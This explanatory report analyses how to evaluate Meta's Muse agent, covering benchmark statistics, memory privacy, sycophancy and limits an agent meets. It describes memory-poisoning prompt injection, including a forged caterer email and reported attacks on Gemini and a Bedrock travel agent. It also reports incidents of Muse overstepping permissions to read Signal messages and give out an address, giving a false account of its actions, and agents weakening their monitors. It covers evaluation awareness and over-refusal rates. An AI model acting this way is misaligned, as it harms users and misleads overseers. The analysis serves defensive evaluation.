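Five runs of each task are enough to estimate pass^3, the chance of three successes in a row. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. If Muse succeeds in four runs, four of those ten choices contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. In general, the estimate of pass^*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *C* successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *N*. Cubing the 80% success rate would instead give 51%. That method tends to overestimate an agent's reliability, especially with few runs.

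Adding tasks helps more than rerunning the same ones, because failures cluster in particular tasks. Li and colleagues' 95% interval for Opus 5 extended about 3.7 points either way with 507 tasks, and it would extend almost 19 points either way with 20 similarly varied tasks. Comparing the two versions task by task narrows the interval, as it did for the planted facts, but a 20-task test can still detect only large improvements.

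#### Checking the grader

A grading fault can look like a difference between agents. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) investigated a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialized one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the benchmark graded only about half of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the remaining runs by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning the agent, closed the gap.

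The same could happen in a test of Muse if a new version ends conversations differently. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the grader graded and keeping the grader's version fixed. If Meta changed its grading between the old version of Muse and the new one, some of the 67% could come from that change.

#### What pass or fail leaves out

Pass-or-fail grades can hide differences in how well agents do a task. Two agents may both book the dinner, but one takes five minutes and asks one question while the other takes an hour and asks nine. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found many such differences. In one programming contest benchmark, the ten best agents had different scores but tied when graded only on whether they had beaten the median human. In a re-run of another benchmark, models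 that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests had discarded.

Most of these benchmarks have a natural quantity to measure, such as a program's speed. A dinner booking doesn't, but the tester can still record the time taken, the number of questions asked and the number of records left wrong. These figures should stay separate from the pass rate, because averaging them together could give a high score to an agent that books the wrong day but gets everything else right.

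## Risks of an assistant that remembers more and gives up less

Meta's two figures measure only the benefits of remembering more and giving up less. An assistant that remembers more holds more information that can leak or turn out to be false. An agent that keeps trying may also get past an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

### What Muse stores about people

Meta stores passwords separately from other data on the user's virtual machine, so Muse can log in to an email account without the password entering the model's context window. When Muse pays through the payment service Link, the shop gets a card number that works only once.

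According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Muse sends limited data off the machine for telemetry (reports on how the software is running) and inference (running the model). A remembered allergy has to be in the context window to affect a reply, so it leaves the machine each time Muse uses it. Meta can probably also read what is on the machine. In September it promised a later version, Muse Confidential VM, with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it".

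Users can disconnect a service, tell Muse to forget something, and opt out of having their conversations used for training. They can also see a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. This trail lists actions, not memories, so it would show that Muse ordered a cake without nuts, but not necessarily everything Muse has stored about Anna. Even after a user tells Muse to forget Anna's nut allergy, the allergy may still be mentioned in an old email that Muse can search. If Meta has already trained a model on the conversation, deleting the record does not change that model's weights.

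Meta says that Muse does not share conversations or the data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems. The rules for Meta AI are different. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a change to Facebook's privacy policy that lets the company use people's prompts, the replies and the actions they request to personalize content and ads. According to Meta's help page on deleting what Meta AI remembers, the chatbot also uses a person's age, gender and interests, including the ads they look at. Someone who mentions hiking to Meta AI may therefore see ads for boots, but mentioning it to Muse should not have that effect. It is less clear what happens when Muse uses the person's Instagram or Facebook account, since those services collect their own data.

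Only the user has these controls. Anna may never have opened Muse, and she has no obvious way to find out that it has a record of her allergy or to delete that record. Krištopaitytė (2026) raised this problem in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, for the friends, relatives and contacts of everyone who uses the agent. Better memory makes the problem bigger, because the details that make Muse useful for a dinner party are mostly about the guests.

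### Planted memories

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, writing instructions into an email, a web page or a document that the agent then follows as if they came from the user. The attack normally ends with the conversation if the agent has no stored memory, but stored memory can let it affect tasks weeks later.

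Suppose the user has hired a caterer, and a forged email in the caterer's name gives a different bank account for deposits. Muse reads the email while looking for the delivery time, and the software saves the new account number as a fact about the caterer. Three weeks later, the user asks Muse to pay the deposit. A search of Muse's memory returns the false number, which looks like any other stored fact. The user's request contains nothing suspicious, and deleting the email would not have helped because the number was already saved.

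Researchers have carried out such attacks on real products. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Google's Gemini to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. After he typed an ordinary reply such as "yes", Gemini saved to its long-term memory that he was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. Later that year Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a web page to plant instructions in the memory of an AI travel agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service. In later sessions the agent sent the user's conversations to the attacker.

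Businesses have tried it as well. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, that told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. Many of the prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Microsoft counted attempts, so this does not show how often they worked.

Shen Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can plant records in an agent's memory just by asking it questions. Their method requires several users to share one memory, so it would not transfer to Muse, which has a separate machine for each user. The caterer's email, however, requires only that Muse read mail from strangers.

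Forgetting less makes a planted memory more dangerous. For example, an attacker might plant a false account number in Muse's memory. If Muse used to forget 24% of the facts a task needed and now forgets 10%, and it treats true and false records alike, the chance that it pays the wrong account rises from 76% to 90%.

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, and that separate models inspect the text going into and out of the main one. These checks and Sentinel, which the agent can't override, run outside the part of the machine where the agent works. Meta also pays up to $130,000 to anyone who finds an injection that works against a single user, which suggests it doesn't consider the problem solved. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by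 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists prompt injection and memory poisoning as problems that developers still have to work on.

Sentinel might not stop the payment to the false caterer, because the user asked for a caterer to be paid. A record of where each memory came from would be more useful. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes such a record for its Copilot assistant, intended to trace a memory from the source text to its effect on later conversations. If Muse had something similar, the approval request could show the user that the account number came from an email and not from her.

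Meta's *Practical AI agent security* advises developers that an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted text, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. It says an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. Muse needs all three even to answer an email from a stranger. Planted memories also weaken any rule that applies to one session at a time, because untrusted text from one session can reappear in another as an apparently trustworthy fact.

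### Agreeing with a remembered user

An assistant that stores details about a user may agree with her too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. For example, if Muse remembers that a user is proud of never having missed a training run, it could be more likely to say yes when she asks whether to run on a sore knee, even though her pride has no bearing on the injury.

*PersistBench*, the benchmark on stored memories, tested 18 models in 2026 on cases where a memory might reinforce a user's bias. The median failure rate was 97%. It was 53% on a second set of cases, where models had to leave out memories that didn't belong in the reply. These cases are meant to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

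In 2025, Shomik Jain and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary use, with two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had information about them, and a short profile like those assistants keep in memory had the largest effect. However, models differed considerably, so the result can't be applied to Muse without testing Muse itself.

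In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 49.2 on Meta's own sycophancy test, where lower is better. That was better than the first Muse Spark's 57.9 but much worse than Claude Opus 4.8's 32.4. A memory test that rewards using what the user said would not detect sycophancy and might even reward it. The planted-fact test could include a few tasks where the right answer is to ignore a remembered opinion.

### Obstacles that should stop an agent

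Muse should try again or find another way to reach a restaurant if its booking page doesn't load, but it should stop and tell the user if the page says that it doesn't accept bookings from software. Such rules are already common. Axios reported that the booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, so a user could lose her account if Muse works around the rule to get her a table. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site and that JPMorgan Chase will not let agents act in its customers' accounts.

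An agent can't always tell a fault it can fix from a limit it should respect. "Access denied" may mean that a login has expired or that the site has banned agents. Reinforcement learning can make evasion more likely if the grader checks only whether a restaurant table was booked, because an agent that evades the ban then gets full marks and one that stops gets none.

According to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their agents unexpectedly hacked other companies and weakened the systems that monitored them. These cases are not evidence of how often Muse does the same, but they show that capable agents can cross limits against their developers' intentions.

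Better memory can make an agent safer, because the agent also has to remember what it has been told not to do. Axios recalled that Summer Yue, the contact person for Meta's April safety report, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it deleted files. Yue said at the time that she had told it to wait for her approval, but that the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long conversation. If Meta's forgetting test includes instructions like hers, part of the 2.4x reduction in forgetting is a gain in safety.

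### Scoring correct stops

The 67% could conceal a problem. For example, a hypothetical test could have 100 obstacles, 60 that Muse is allowed to work around and 40 that are prohibitions.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted workarounds found (of 60) | 27 (45%) | 45 (75%) |
| Prohibitions breached (of 40) | 2 (5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Correct stops (of 40) | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |

The new model gets unstuck 67% more often than the old one (45 times compared with 27), but it also breaches four times as many prohibitions (8 compared with 2). A test that didn't distinguish between the two kinds of obstacle would count those breaches as successes and make the result look even better for Meta, an 83% improvement from 29 obstacles passed to 53.

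Adding correct stops to the score helps, but the new model still comes out ahead, doing the right thing in 45 + 32 = 77 cases against the old model's 27 + 38 = 65. This total counts a breach as no worse than a missed workaround. If each workaround instead earns one point and each breach loses *c* points, the old model scores 27 − 2*c* and the new one 45 − 8*c*, which are equal when *c* is 3. The old model is therefore better if a breach does more than three times as much harm as a workaround does good. A breach that loses someone a dinner table probably does less harm than that, but one that sends a private address to a stranger could easily do more. Meta should therefore publish the workaround and breach rates separately so that readers can weigh them.

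Needless stops have a cost too, because an agent could avoid every breach by giving up whenever it met an obstacle. Meta's tests of a related ability show the trade-off. AgentHarm gives agents harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives these results:

| Model | Carried out harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
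| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5% | 21.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.4% | 5.7% |

Models that carried out fewer harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. A reader who cared about one of these rates but saw only the other would therefore pick the wrong model.

Meta's main answer to the problem of persistence is that Muse should ask before important actions, such as sending an email or buying something. In *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that Meta also trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission, and that Meta recommends in the model card that a human confirm any irreversible action beforehand.

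Asking the user for approval works well when the agent recognizes that an action is important and the user reads the request. It fails if the user approves by reflex, as Meta's executives feared, or if the request leaves out something important, such as a restaurant's ban on bookings by agents.

### Incidents with Muse

Reports of trouble began within weeks of the launch. In September, a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on an approval that Robb had already given. Either explanation is bad for a safeguard that relies on approval, because Robb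 did not know what he had allowed.

In October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that finding them took no hacking skill.

The most detailed account is Paul's November report for Reuters. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly connected to it. Another employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it told him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the accounts were someone else's.

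Reuters reproduced the access to Signal with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On an Android phone, Muse read them from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility settings. In both cases it bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps, and relied on permissions from the initial setup.

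A test of persistence might count this as a success, because the testers asked for the messages and Muse found another route when the normal one was unavailable. For the employee it was a breach, because she had not asked for anything and thought her messages were out of reach. Encryption did not protect them, since it covers messages on their way between phones, not on a screen where another program can read them.

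Meta's spokesman called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can reach other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. The company told Ma that users must opt in to notification access on Android and confirm screen recording twice on a Mac. However, one employee found that notification access was on by default on his Android phone. Both accounts may be true, since Ma also reported that employees have access to different versions of Muse than the public does. A user who explicitly allows notification access so that Muse can remind her of appointments may still not expect it to read her sister's messages.

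Meta said the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of the stranger messages, including the bank balances. A member of its AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions had caused this, and that they tended to produce messages about money and security. The spokesman said Meta had already dealt with many of these cases. Paul could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. Meta's explanation is plausible, because a model told to start a conversation when it has nothing to report may well invent something. Invented balances would mean no data leaked, but a user who believed one might still overdraw her account. Meta's terms make users responsible for what the agent does.

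Also in November, an Inc. columnist accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reported that Muse had then given a false account of what it was doing. Apple changed its operating system soon afterwards to give people more control over the data agents use.

These incidents don't show how often the assistant fails. There are only two dozen posts for more than 10 million downloads, but most users never report a problem, and some would not notice one. The incidents also can't be attributed to the specialized models, because several happened before 6 November and the employees may have been using other versions. The Signal problem seems to come from the software and its permissions, so a new model might not fix it, and a more persistent one could make it worse.

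### Safety tests of the Muse models

Meta's safety reports show a large improvement between April and July. The July report compares the first Muse Spark with version 1.1 on two tests of prompt injection and one of misbehaviour. The misbehaviour test, Agentic Misalignment, puts a model in an invented situation, such as being about to be replaced, and checks whether it does something harmful to prevent that. Lower scores are better.

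| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (successful injections) | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GraySwan ART (successful injections) | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Meta ran the injection tests on the model without the defences around it, so attacks on Muse should succeed less often than they did in the tests. Meta also acknowledges in the report that version 1.1 trailed the best models in some situations, such as when instructions were hidden in files.

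A 0.7% success rate is low for a single attack, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. If an attacker sent 100 different emails, each with an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. Attackers can also raise their chances by adapting their wording to whatever gets through.

The fall in the misalignment score is harder to interpret because models can sometimes recognize a test. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, outside testers at Apollo Research found that the first Muse Spark showed awareness of being evaluated more often than any other model they had tested. Meta then found evidence that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and they mostly involved external tests with publicly available material.

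Agentic Misalignment is a public test, so version 1.1 could have improved on it partly by recognizing it. Between April and July, the Muse Spark models also improved from 29.3 to 55.1 on a measure of situational awareness, or what a model can work out about its circumstances. That increase doesn't show that version 1.1 behaved well because it recognized the test. The same problem would affect a test of whether an agent stops when it should. An agent might respect an obviously artificial prohibition and still evade a real one, so the prohibitions in a test should look like those on ordinary websites.

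The Muse Wonder model card concentrates on catastrophic risks. Pogorelec reported that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk in all areas as moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Meta called Muse Wonder its most aligned model to date, which is hard to check until the full report is out. Meta promised that report, with more safety evaluations, "soon". The card's warning about errors in multi-step reasoning probably matters more for everyday tasks such as planning a dinner.

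### Whether the specialized models had their own evaluation

Meta does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of the specialized models. It may have tested them internally, or decided that its assessment of Muse Wonder covers them. It reasoned similarly in July, when it tested Muse Spark 1.1 as developers would use it and treated the result as an upper limit on the added risk in its other products, including Meta AI.

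That reasoning is sound for dangerous knowledge, because the specialized models are unlikely to know more than Muse Wonder about making weapons if they are smaller and learned from it. It does not hold for behavior, because a smaller model may be easier to fool with a forged email and can pick up its teacher's faults along with its skills. Training on errands full of obstacles could also make it more willing than Muse Wonder to break rules, particularly if the grader gave credit only for finished errands.

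Meta already has most of the tests it would need to check for these risks. It could run July's prompt-injection and sycophancy tests on the specialized models with a stored memory in place, and repeat them inside Muse with Sentinel switched on. It would also have to add prohibitions to its test of getting unstuck, if it has not already, and publish the number of breaches next to the 67%.
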